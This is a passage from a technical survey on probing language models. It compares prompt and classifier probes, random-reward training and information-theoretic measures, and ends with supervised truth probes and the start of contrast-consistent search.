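| Phrase type | 86.7 (36.0) | 82.1 (45.2) | 71.3 (42.7) | 35.7 |
| Name type | 93.8 (15.9) | 88.4 (35.9) | 87.8 (29.8) | 15.9 |
| Role in event | 85.5 (33.4) | 84.1 (53.1) | 77.4 (48.0) | 33.4 |
| Same referent | 90.5 (78.3) | 87.1 (78.3) | 81.2 (78.3) | 78.3 |

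The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the random network's score in brackets. On the trained model, the prompt probe was the most accurate on all five tasks. On the random network, it did almost exactly as well as always giving the most common label, while the classifier probes did much better on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the prompt probe learns very little by itself.

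### When the two controls disagree

They then ran a control task in which, as in Hewitt and Liang's, every word has a randomly chosen part of speech.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

The prompt probe had the lowest selectivity of the three, meaning the smallest gap between accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones. Li and colleagues questioned the control task, arguing that if a control score measured only what the probe learns by itself, it should not depend on which hidden states the probe reads. But all three probes' control scores fell on the random network, with the prompt probe's dropping from 74.5 to 7.7 percent. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the representations as well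 as the probe, and they stood by the random-model result.

They are right about the control task, because random tags are easier to memorize when the hidden states keep words distinct. But the prefix still had to learn those tags from the labelled examples, so a prefix can learn a lot when it acts on a working language model.

The random-model control can't detect this because it removes the working model. Zhong and colleagues' test of AutoPrompt on a random BERT had the same limitation. Li and colleagues' explanation of their results also counts against their conclusion. They suggest that a prefix works by adjusting the computation inside each layer, and that the noise in a random network keeps it from learning to do so. If so, the prefix's low score on a random network shows only that it can't learn without a working model.

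The resolution therefore doesn't show that the prompt probe learns little by itself. The random network does show that the prompt probe's accuracy depends on pretraining. Pretraining may have taught GPT-2 parts of speech or made it easy to steer towards new tasks, and probably did both. Repeating the comparison with few labelled examples might help separate the two effects.

### Grammaticality: a classifier against sentence probabilities

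A language model also assigns a probability to every sentence, so a researcher can test the model's knowledge of grammar without a prompt or a classifier. But probability depends on much besides grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, yet it may well be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compared sentence probabilities with a linear probe in six models that had no training as assistants. They scored a sentence of *T* tokens by its average log-probability:

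score = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w_t* | *w*₁, …, *w*_{*t*−1})

To train the probe, they took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had written or collected, whose errors are much subtler.

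One test set, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs like "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct sentence gets the higher score. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, even if the two have nothing in common. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table gives 95 percent intervals, or one number where both ends round to the same value.

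| Model | BLiMP pairs: probability | BLiMP pairs: probe | BLiMP AUC: probability | BLiMP AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.77–0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.75–0.76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |

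The probe also did better than probability on two other English test sets. On CoLA, its AUC was between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for probability. On SyntaxGym, the probe scored between 0.55 and 0.71, while probability was close to chance.

The size of the probe's lead depends on the measure. For OLMo-3-7B, it is about 0.10 by AUC but only about 0.01 on pairs. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so the effects of length and rare words on probability mostly cancel out. AUC also compares unrelated sentences, where these effects can outweigh the effect of a grammatical error. Much of the probe's lead on AUC may therefore come from its ability to ignore these effects rather than from grammatical knowledge that the model's output lacks.

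The results for individual kinds of error show the same thing. BLiMP has 12 categories, which makes 72 comparisons across the six models. By AUC the probe won 71 and tied one. On pairs it won 51, lost 19 and tied two. These are some of the paired results for the models with the smallest and largest overall leads:

| Kind of error | OLMo-3-7B: probability | OLMo-3-7B: probe | Gemma-2-9B: probability | Gemma-2-9B: probe |
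|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("the cats … itself") | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ellipsis (leaving out repeated words) | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Argument structure (which nouns a verb allows) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Words like "ever" that need a suitable context | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Quantifiers | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

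Probability was better on reflexives and ellipsis in all six models. Neither method, therefore, fully measures what a model has learned about grammar.

The best evidence that the probe did not learn grammar from its own training sentences comes from other languages. Wang and colleagues tested the English-trained probe on six of them, using the Llama and Gemma models. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 on Swedish and 0.65 on Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. The probe's training labels contained no information about Swedish or Russian, so it must have come from the model. The choice of measure matters here too, because on Dutch pairs probability did better than the probe for all four models.

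It is less certain that the probe detects grammar. Damaged sentences are also surprising, so the probe might respond to any sign that something has gone wrong. Two results suggest it isn't just measuring probability. First, its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, from 0.09 to 0.47. Second, probability did better than the probe at telling apart pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible. A probe that measured general surprise should have done well on these pairs.

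Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether sentences were acceptable, after showing them a few examples. The probe beat this method on every test set with every model. But these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the smaller ones answered almost at random on BLiMP, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current assistant would answer the question.

### Rewards from a coin toss

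Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability, but, like a classifier probe, it may teach the task. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training models with random rewards.

They used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and an update makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. Normally a program rewards the correct answers. Mao and colleagues tossed a virtual coin for each answer instead, and they proved that the reward then carries no information about correctness:

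*I*(*R*; *C* | *H*, *X*) = 0

Here *R* is the reward, *C* is whether the answer is correct, *H* is the training so far and *X* is the question. If someone replaced the answer key, the training would proceed in exactly the same way.

They call what they want to measure reachability. It is the highest average score that a model can reach from its current state with a given amount of training and a given set of permitted methods. Random-reward training is one such method, so its average gain,

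Δ = average score after training − score before training,

is a lower bound on how much the model can improve without being told which answers are right.

The main experiment used 37 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. Twenty-five came from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems and kept 200 for testing. They trained each snapshot four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. Each run had 500 updates, with four answers per question.

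| Snapshot (tokens of training) | Score before | After correct rewards | After random rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion | 0.5 | 0.0–2.0 | 0.0–2.0 | +0.5 |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5 | 3.5–8.5 | 0.0–4.5 | −0.5 |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5 | 16.5–55.0 | 1.5–4.0 | −0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5 | 61.5–90.5 | 2.0–13.0 | +4.3 |
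| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5 | 98.5–100.0 | 2.5–77.5 | +26.8 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion more | 19.0 | 98.5–100.0 | 0.0–20.0 | −11.8 |
| Mid-training, 50 billion more | 20.5 | 99.0–100.0 | 0.0–23.5 | −6.7 |

The two snapshots that started at 3.5 percent responded very differently to correct rewards, so models with the same score can differ greatly in how easily they learn. Mao and colleagues describe three stages: at first neither kind of reward helps, then correct rewards help, and in mid-training random rewards can help too. None of the 200 random-reward runs that started from pretraining snapshots ended at 50 percent or more, compared with 15 of the 96 that started from mid-training.

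The result for the third stage, mid-training, is much less clear by Mao and colleagues' own measure, the average gain. Across the 12 mid-training snapshots, random rewards raised the score by an average of only 3.7 points, less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining, where they call the effect weak. Four of the 12 snapshots got worse on average. Mid-training differed in that a few runs did extremely well while others collapsed.

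This is roughly what one would expect from coin tosses, which push the model in no particular direction on average. A run may gain a useful change by chance and later lose it. To find the successful runs, a researcher has to check them against the answer key. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs can add at most three bits of information about the answers, but also note that a single bit is enough to choose a perfect run over a failed one.

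### Did the training teach arithmetic?

The strongest evidence that this training didn't teach the model arithmetic comes from runs in which it never saw an arithmetic problem. Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training snapshot on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced each question with random tokens. One run's score rose from about 20 percent to 68.5 percent. When they instead used unrelated questions from a general-knowledge test, one run reached 86.5 percent. Neither the rewards nor the questions could have taught the model arithmetic, so it must have learned most of what it needed earlier, and its mid-training data did include similar maths problems.

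These successes were rare. With random tokens, 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points, and the average score fell slightly. When Mao and colleagues also removed the maths instruction, no run changed by more than ten points in either direction, whereas 16 of 32 did when the instruction was present. This is good evidence that the instruction makes the model respond more to training, but weaker evidence that it makes improvement more likely.

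Another possibility is that training changed how the model presented its answers. Before the extra training, the models often answered a question and then invented another one, so the scoring program might pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues rescored these models and ignored everything after the next "Question:", the model from the end of pretraining scored 41.5 percent instead of 2.5. The first mid-training snapshot scored 14.5 percent instead of 13.5, so it now ranked below the end-of-pretraining model rather than above it. Much of the end-of-pretraining model's apparent gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering.

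The gains in mid-training are better supported. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained both snapshots on identical answers with identical random rewards, so that neither could benefit from writing better answers. By the stricter scoring, the mid-training snapshot improved from 14.5 percent to an average of 38 or 39, depending on which model had written the answers, while the earlier snapshot fell from 41.5 percent to 29 or 21. But the mid-training snapshot's average after training was still slightly below the earlier one's initial score. Random rewards may have partly restored an ability that mid-training had made harder to express.

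The way models present their answers can also account for gains from correct rewards in other models. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one set of science questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points when a program looked only for answers in a box, but 9.8 points when a program also read answers in the text of the same outputs. Format accounted for 82 percent of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights, but almost none of it for a pair with 32 billion weights.

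Random rewards answer part of the worry that training teaches the task. A large gain that holds up under a different scoring method is good evidence that the model had already learned most of what it needed. Failure to improve tells us very little, since most runs fail even on snapshots where others succeed. When a model improves only with correct rewards, it remains unclear whether training taught it the task or drew on what it already knew. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the name of the training method can't answer this question, because reinforcement learning may either make an existing behaviour more common or help a model find a new one.

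### Where the methods agree

On GPT-2, the prompt probe and both classifier probes were more accurate with trained weights than with random ones on every task, so the conclusion that pretraining helps with all five tasks does not depend on the choice of probe. But on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the linear probe was only 2.9 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The order of the tasks by accuracy was also nearly the same for each probe, with parts of speech first and types of name second.

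The three probes located the information in different parts of the model. Earlier work on BERT had suggested that grammar appears in lower layers and meaning in higher ones. Li and colleagues' multilayer probe reproduced this order in GPT-2, with parts of speech lowest, but the prompt probe put parts of speech highest of the five tasks. The methods used to locate the information may partly explain the difference. For the multilayer probe, Li and colleagues used the weight it gave to each layer. For the linear and prompt probes, they found which 96 of the model's 144 attention heads each task needed most. But the linear and prompt probes also gave different orders from each other, even though they shared a method.

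The grammaticality results are similar. Sentence probabilities and the classifier both show that the models distinguish many grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The hidden states may reveal more than the output, depending on the kind of error and on whether the sentences compared are matched pairs or unrelated.

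## What information theory says about choosing a probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Tiago Pimentel and his co-authors argue for using the best available classifier as a probe, and reject the worry that it may learn the task by itself. They assume that a probe is meant to measure how much information the hidden states contain about a label. The same assumption leads to the stranger conclusion that this amount hardly depends on the language model. Later papers, including one by Pimentel, avoid this conclusion by limiting what the probe can compute or how much data it can learn from.

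### How a probe's errors measure information

The entropy of a label *T* is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone its value, using the best possible code:

*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

Four equally common labels have an entropy of 2 bits. The English data in the paper has 16 parts of speech, some much more common than others, and an entropy of 3.61 bits. Someone who can also see a word's hidden state, *R*, needs fewer bits, because the hidden state makes some tags much less likely. The saving is the mutual information:

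*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Calculating *H*(*T* | *R*) requires the true probability of each tag given each hidden state, *p*, which nobody knows. A probe supplies an estimate, *q*. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 1/2, that tag costs 1 bit, and if it gives a probability of 1/8, the tag costs 3 bits. The average cost is the probe's cross-entropy. It equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty for the probe's errors:

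cross-entropy = *H*(*T* | *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The penalty is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − cross-entropy

With multilingual BERT, the best English probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on test data. The part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, so the hidden states contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech. A better probe raises this lower bound, but apart from sampling error, no probe can raise it above the true value. From this point of view, requiring a linear probe only makes the estimate worse. Petroni and colleagues make the same kind of lower-bound argument for prompts.

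### Why the information is almost always there

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation can add information about a label to its input. For a sentence *S* and any function *f*,

*I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

BERT's hidden states are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They contain exactly as much if every sentence produces different hidden states, because someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the hidden states to the sentence, and that calculation can't add information either. Pimentel and his co-authors assume that each sentence's hidden states are unique because two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same list of real numbers.

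Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a text generator starts from random weights and trains by standard gradient descent, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states at all positions of a layer. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a program can try vocabulary tokens in the first position until the state matches, then do the same for each later position.

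The proof doesn't cover BERT, and it has exceptions, such as when a model's numbers are rounded to low precision. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recovery has a single correct answer, but computing it efficiently is still difficult.

The theorem also implies that a network with random weights has as much mutual information with parts of speech as a trained one, so mutual information can't be used to measure what pretraining contributed.

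The gap between information and knowledge is even wider for facts. The name "Dante Alighieri" identifies one person, who has one birthplace. An ideal observer who knows the true probability of every birthplace given every name could determine the birthplace from the name alone, so the name already contains all the information about the birthplace that any hidden state could. BERT may have learned how to get from the name to the city, but mutual information doesn't measure that. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise says that the goal is to find out how the model organizes existing information and whether it may use it, rather than to find knowledge in the hidden states that the input lacked.

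Pimentel and his co-authors call the search for syntax in hidden states "nonsensical" under their definition, because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would reveal only facts about language, such as how much a word's context helps in tagging it. They recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information instead, but they don't say how to measure that.

### Control functions in eleven languages

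The paper still offers a way to put a probe's score in context. A control task changes the labels, while a control function, *c*, changes the input. Here it replaces each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the effect of the rest of the sentence. The difference is called the gain:

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

One set of fixed vectors came from fastText, which learns from text but gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each language and set of vectors, the team trained 50 probes of various sizes and used the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. These are some of the results for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The figures are the bits of uncertainty left when the probe makes predictions from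 the vectors.

| Language | Part of speech: BERT | Part of speech: fastText | Dependency label: BERT | Dependency label: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages, but it did better on dependency labels in all 11. The largest gain on dependency labels, in English, was 12 percent of the label's entropy. Pimentel and his co-authors conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. But that percentage makes the difference look small, since BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty about English dependency labels that fastText leaves.

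If the hidden state identifies the word, it contains at least as much information as a vector for that word, so negative gains, such as the one for Turkish, can't be real. Apart from sampling error, the Turkish BERT probe must therefore have been at least 0.13 bits worse than a perfect probe, nearly as much as the whole English gain on parts of speech (0.16 bits).

A second set of fixed vectors shows the problem more clearly. These vectors started out random and only identified the word, so in theory they should be as informative as fastText's. In Turkish, they left 0.88 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, while fastText's left 0.23. The team trained the strongest probes it could to measure information, but the results largely reflected how easy the information was to extract.

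### Whether the two controls are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equations to defend Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may have learned the task by itself. Rearranged, the equations say that

cross-entropy = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

A low cross-entropy can mean the hidden states are informative (the second term is large) or the probe has learned the task well (the third is small). The two sides are partly discussing different comparisons. For a single set of hidden states, the second term is fixed, so a lower cross-entropy always means a better estimate. But when a researcher compares two models, either term could explain a difference in cross-entropy.

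Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Both methods subtract one cross-entropy from another, so apart from a constant, they have the same kind of error, which is the KL term on the real task minus the KL term on the control. The two terms cancel if the probe fits the real task and the control equally well.

Belinkov accepts that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but the practical evidence is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations by each criterion. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They say the criteria agree highly because scoring the same control by accuracy and by cross-entropy gave correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). These results more naturally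 suggest that none of these criteria ranks probes reliably.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes completely random controls. Hewitt and Liang give a word the same control tag every time it appears, and fastText vectors contain a lot of information about grammar.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message containing an enemy's plans. In Shannon's sense, the message carries information about the plans because such an observer could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't.

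Their alternative starts by fixing a class of predictors, *V*, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the class can achieve:

*H_V*(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*(*y* | *x*)

The usable information is the improvement from seeing *X* at all:

*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y* | nothing) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

The class *V* must include predictors that ignore *X*, so seeing *X* can never make the best prediction worse. If *V* contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear classifiers, a linear probe is appropriate, because the restriction is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

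Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because processing can increase it. Decrypting a message makes its contents usable, and a language model's layers may do something similar for grammar. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, since the processing only makes existing information easier to use. Processing can also make information harder to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a label stored in a highly nonlinear form, where total information is high but usable information is low.

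Limiting the class of predictors also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, but for a limited class, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. This bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

Conditional probing, a 2021 method by John Hewitt and others, uses this definition to deal with the negative gains. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that the researcher trains one probe on the word embeddings and another on the embeddings together with a deeper layer's hidden states. The second probe can ignore the extra numbers, so in principle it can't do worse. Comparing probes trained on each layer alone penalizes a deeper layer for losing information about the word's identity, even if it has added information about context. Using the combined probe, Hewitt and his co-authors found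 that deeper layers added more than the separate comparisons had suggested.

### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers still have to choose the class of probes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) accept that choosing probes only for accuracy reveals nothing about the model, and show that choosing them only for simplicity fails too. With the simplest linear probes, vectors that only identify the word did better than BERT's hidden states. This is because a table of the tags each word had in the training data gets 86 percent of English parts of speech right, and a very simple probe can't use much else.

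They therefore train many probes on each set of vectors and keep the ones that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarizes how well a set of vectors does across the whole range of probe complexity. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorize shuffled labels in its training data.

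Even in this comparison, simple fastText vectors beat BERT on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity, when complexity was measured by the size of a linear probe's weights. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy and switched to predicting the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. In English, BERT's area was then 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), which had by far the least training data.

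### Counting the bits it takes to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In their online code, Alice and Bob first agree on a type of probe and exactly how to train it. Alice then sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any prediction. With 950,028 words and 45 tags, that is 950 labels at about 5.5 bits each. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next 950. A tag that the probe thought 99 percent likely costs her about 0.01 bits, while one that it thought 1 percent likely costs 6.6. Bob has an identical probe, so he can decode the message. They then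 retrain on all 1,900 labels, Alice sends the next block, and they continue with larger and larger blocks until Bob has every label. The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p_i*(labels in block *i* + 1 | their hidden states)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p_i* is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Two probes may end up equally accurate, but the one that needed fewer examples to get there produces the shorter code.

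Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's control task and a probe with two nonlinear layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

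With word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, which depend only on the word, than on the real ones. But the random tags took 75 percent more bits to send, because the probe had to memorize them. Code length also separates the first two layers more clearly than accuracy does. Their accuracies are so close that which one scores higher can depend on the probe's random starting values, but the second layer's code is 20 percent longer than the first's.

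A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Training with it also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, the probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. It ended with 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. This fits Hewitt and Liang's results with smaller probes, but Voita and Titov didn't have to try different sizes by hand.

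Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. Pimentel and colleagues note in *Pareto Probing* that the variational code needs a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can choose one that favours almost any probe. The online code doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how many labels Alice has to send.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the amount of labelled data can change which representation gives the shortest code. With 461 labelled words, ELMo's word embeddings gave the shortest code, 12 percent shorter than the first layer's. With 474,838 words, the embeddings' code was 76 percent longer than the first layer's. Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target for the probe's loss and counting the examples it needs to reach it. At their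 target, the first layer needed about 238,000 examples, the second needed all 474,838, and the embeddings never reached it. The researcher still has to choose the target, but must state it.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the 2020 argument. They say it described only what happens with unlimited data, and they define information relative to an observer who has seen *N* labelled examples. This quantity can be negative. For example, with very few English dependency labels, probes on BERT-like hidden states overfitted and did worse than counting how common each label was, while fastText vectors helped from the start. With enough examples, random word vectors nearly caught up with fastText on English parts of speech, as the 2020 theory predicts. The differences between representations appear with fewer examples, in how quickly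 a probe learns.

### How many bits fit in a prompt

The following calculation applies the reasoning in these papers to prompts, though it appears in none of them. It extends the earlier limit of 240 bits for sentiment prompts to prompts for facts. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes a logistic probe on hidden states of 768 numbers as having 769 weights of 32 bits each.

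| Probe | What training can choose | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five trigger tokens | 5 choices from about 29,000 tokens | 74 |
| Five prompt vectors | 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers | 122,880 |
| Linear probe, per class | 769 numbers | 24,608 |
| Linear probe, 100 cities | 76,900 numbers | 2,460,800 |

At about 15 bits per token, 74 bits can specify five arbitrary answers. A search can do a little better because it can find whichever prompt gets the most facts right, without fixing in advance which facts those are.

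One of LAMA's two capital relations has 233 facts. Suppose that each answer were chosen at random from 233 possibilities, and that the prompt search could see all the answers. There are about 2⁷⁴ possible five-token prompts, and the chance that any one of them gets at least 24 answers right is less than a hundredth of one in 2⁷⁴. Even the best prompt would therefore almost certainly get no more than 23 right, or 10 percent. AutoPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 58 percent on the two capital relations without access to the test answers, so most of those capitals must have come from BERT.

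A short prompt can't memorize many separate facts, but it can easily encode which answer is most common. Telling the model to give that answer takes at most 15 bits, as with the prompt that made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone. On LAMA's continent questions, always answering "Antarctica" would be 72 percent accurate. When the answers are varied, a prompt's small size is therefore strong evidence that the facts came from the model, but it is almost no evidence when most questions share one answer.

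Five prompt vectors could in principle store more than 8,000 arbitrary answers, while LAMA has at most 1,000 test facts per relation. The capacity limits of prompt vectors and linear probes are both too high to rule out much.

Even a probe with few parameters can learn something by itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, argue that their nearly linear probe has too few trainable parameters to solve complex tasks without the model's help. They report that on a network with random weights, the probe does about as well as always giving the most common answer. That is true of most of their tasks, but not of multiple-choice deduction problems with four options, where guessing gives 25 percent. On those, the probe scored 35 to 57 percent on the random network and 89 to 100 percent on the trained one, so most of its success still depended on pretraining.

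### Whether this makes knowledge arbitrary

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative", and this applies to any statement about how much a model knows. With a linear probe, the observer sees the hidden states and can apply any linear classifier it can learn from the labelled examples. With AutoPrompt, the observer sees the question as text, can use all of BERT's weights, and can add five words. The two methods can give different results without either being wrong, as prompts and a linear classifier did for entailment on RTE.

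Once a researcher has fixed the class of predictors and the amount of data, a probe's result is a fact about the model that others can check. Similarly, how far away someone can read a road sign depends on their eyesight, but one can measure that distance for a given person.

The choice of observer can be arbitrary, and Pimentel and Cotterell criticize the usual restriction to linear probes for this reason. The choice should be justified by the question being asked. If the question is what ordinary users can get from a model, the right observer is someone who writes prompts and has no labelled examples. If it is what a monitoring tool can detect in hidden states, the right observer is the classifier the tool will use, trained on as much data as its builders will have. If it is what the model itself can use, the right observer is the rest of the model, and nobody has shown that later layers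 can use only the information that a linear classifier can.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends asking separately whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires. Some findings, such as BERT's advantage over fastText in parsing English, hold for many observers, so the exact choice of probe matters less. Others, such as the ranking of ELMo's layers, change with the number of examples and mean little unless the researcher reports that number. Shin and colleagues' claim about BERT's factual knowledge also needs its conditions reported, because it holds for an observer who can use labelled facts to choose a few words for each relation.

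## Truth probes: how training labels and objectives change what is found

What a probe finds depends on what researchers train it to predict, as well as on the class of classifier and the number of examples. Choosing what to predict is hardest for truth probes, because they are meant to detect from hidden states whether a model takes a statement to be true, and nobody has a list of the model's beliefs to use as labels. Some researchers label statements by whether they are actually true. Others use no truth labels and look for a pattern that beliefs ought to follow.

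### Training on true and false statements

A supervised truth probe is a classifier probe with two labels, true and false. In its linear form, it computes

*p*(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is usually the hidden state at the statement's last token, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned adjustment, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call *w* a truth direction if true statements of many kinds lie further along it than false ones.

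Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. Their statements covered six topics, and they tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. They made most of the false statements by randomly replacing part of a true one, for example by changing hydrogen's atomic number to 34. With hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 2-7B, the probes were right 83.0 percent of the time. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got 82.8 percent.

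Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough models represent the truth of statements linearly. Their mass-mean probe needs hardly any training because it uses the direction from the average hidden state of the false statements to that of the true ones.

Random weights don't produce such a direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. All four had an AUC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes therefore depended on something the model learned in pretraining. But pretraining also teaches a model which words tend to occur together, and making a statement false by random replacement usually combines words that rarely do. The comparison with random weights therefore can't show whether the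 model knows that a statement is false or only registers that its wording is unusual.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels also limit a truth probe to questions that people can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method designed to work without labeled answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

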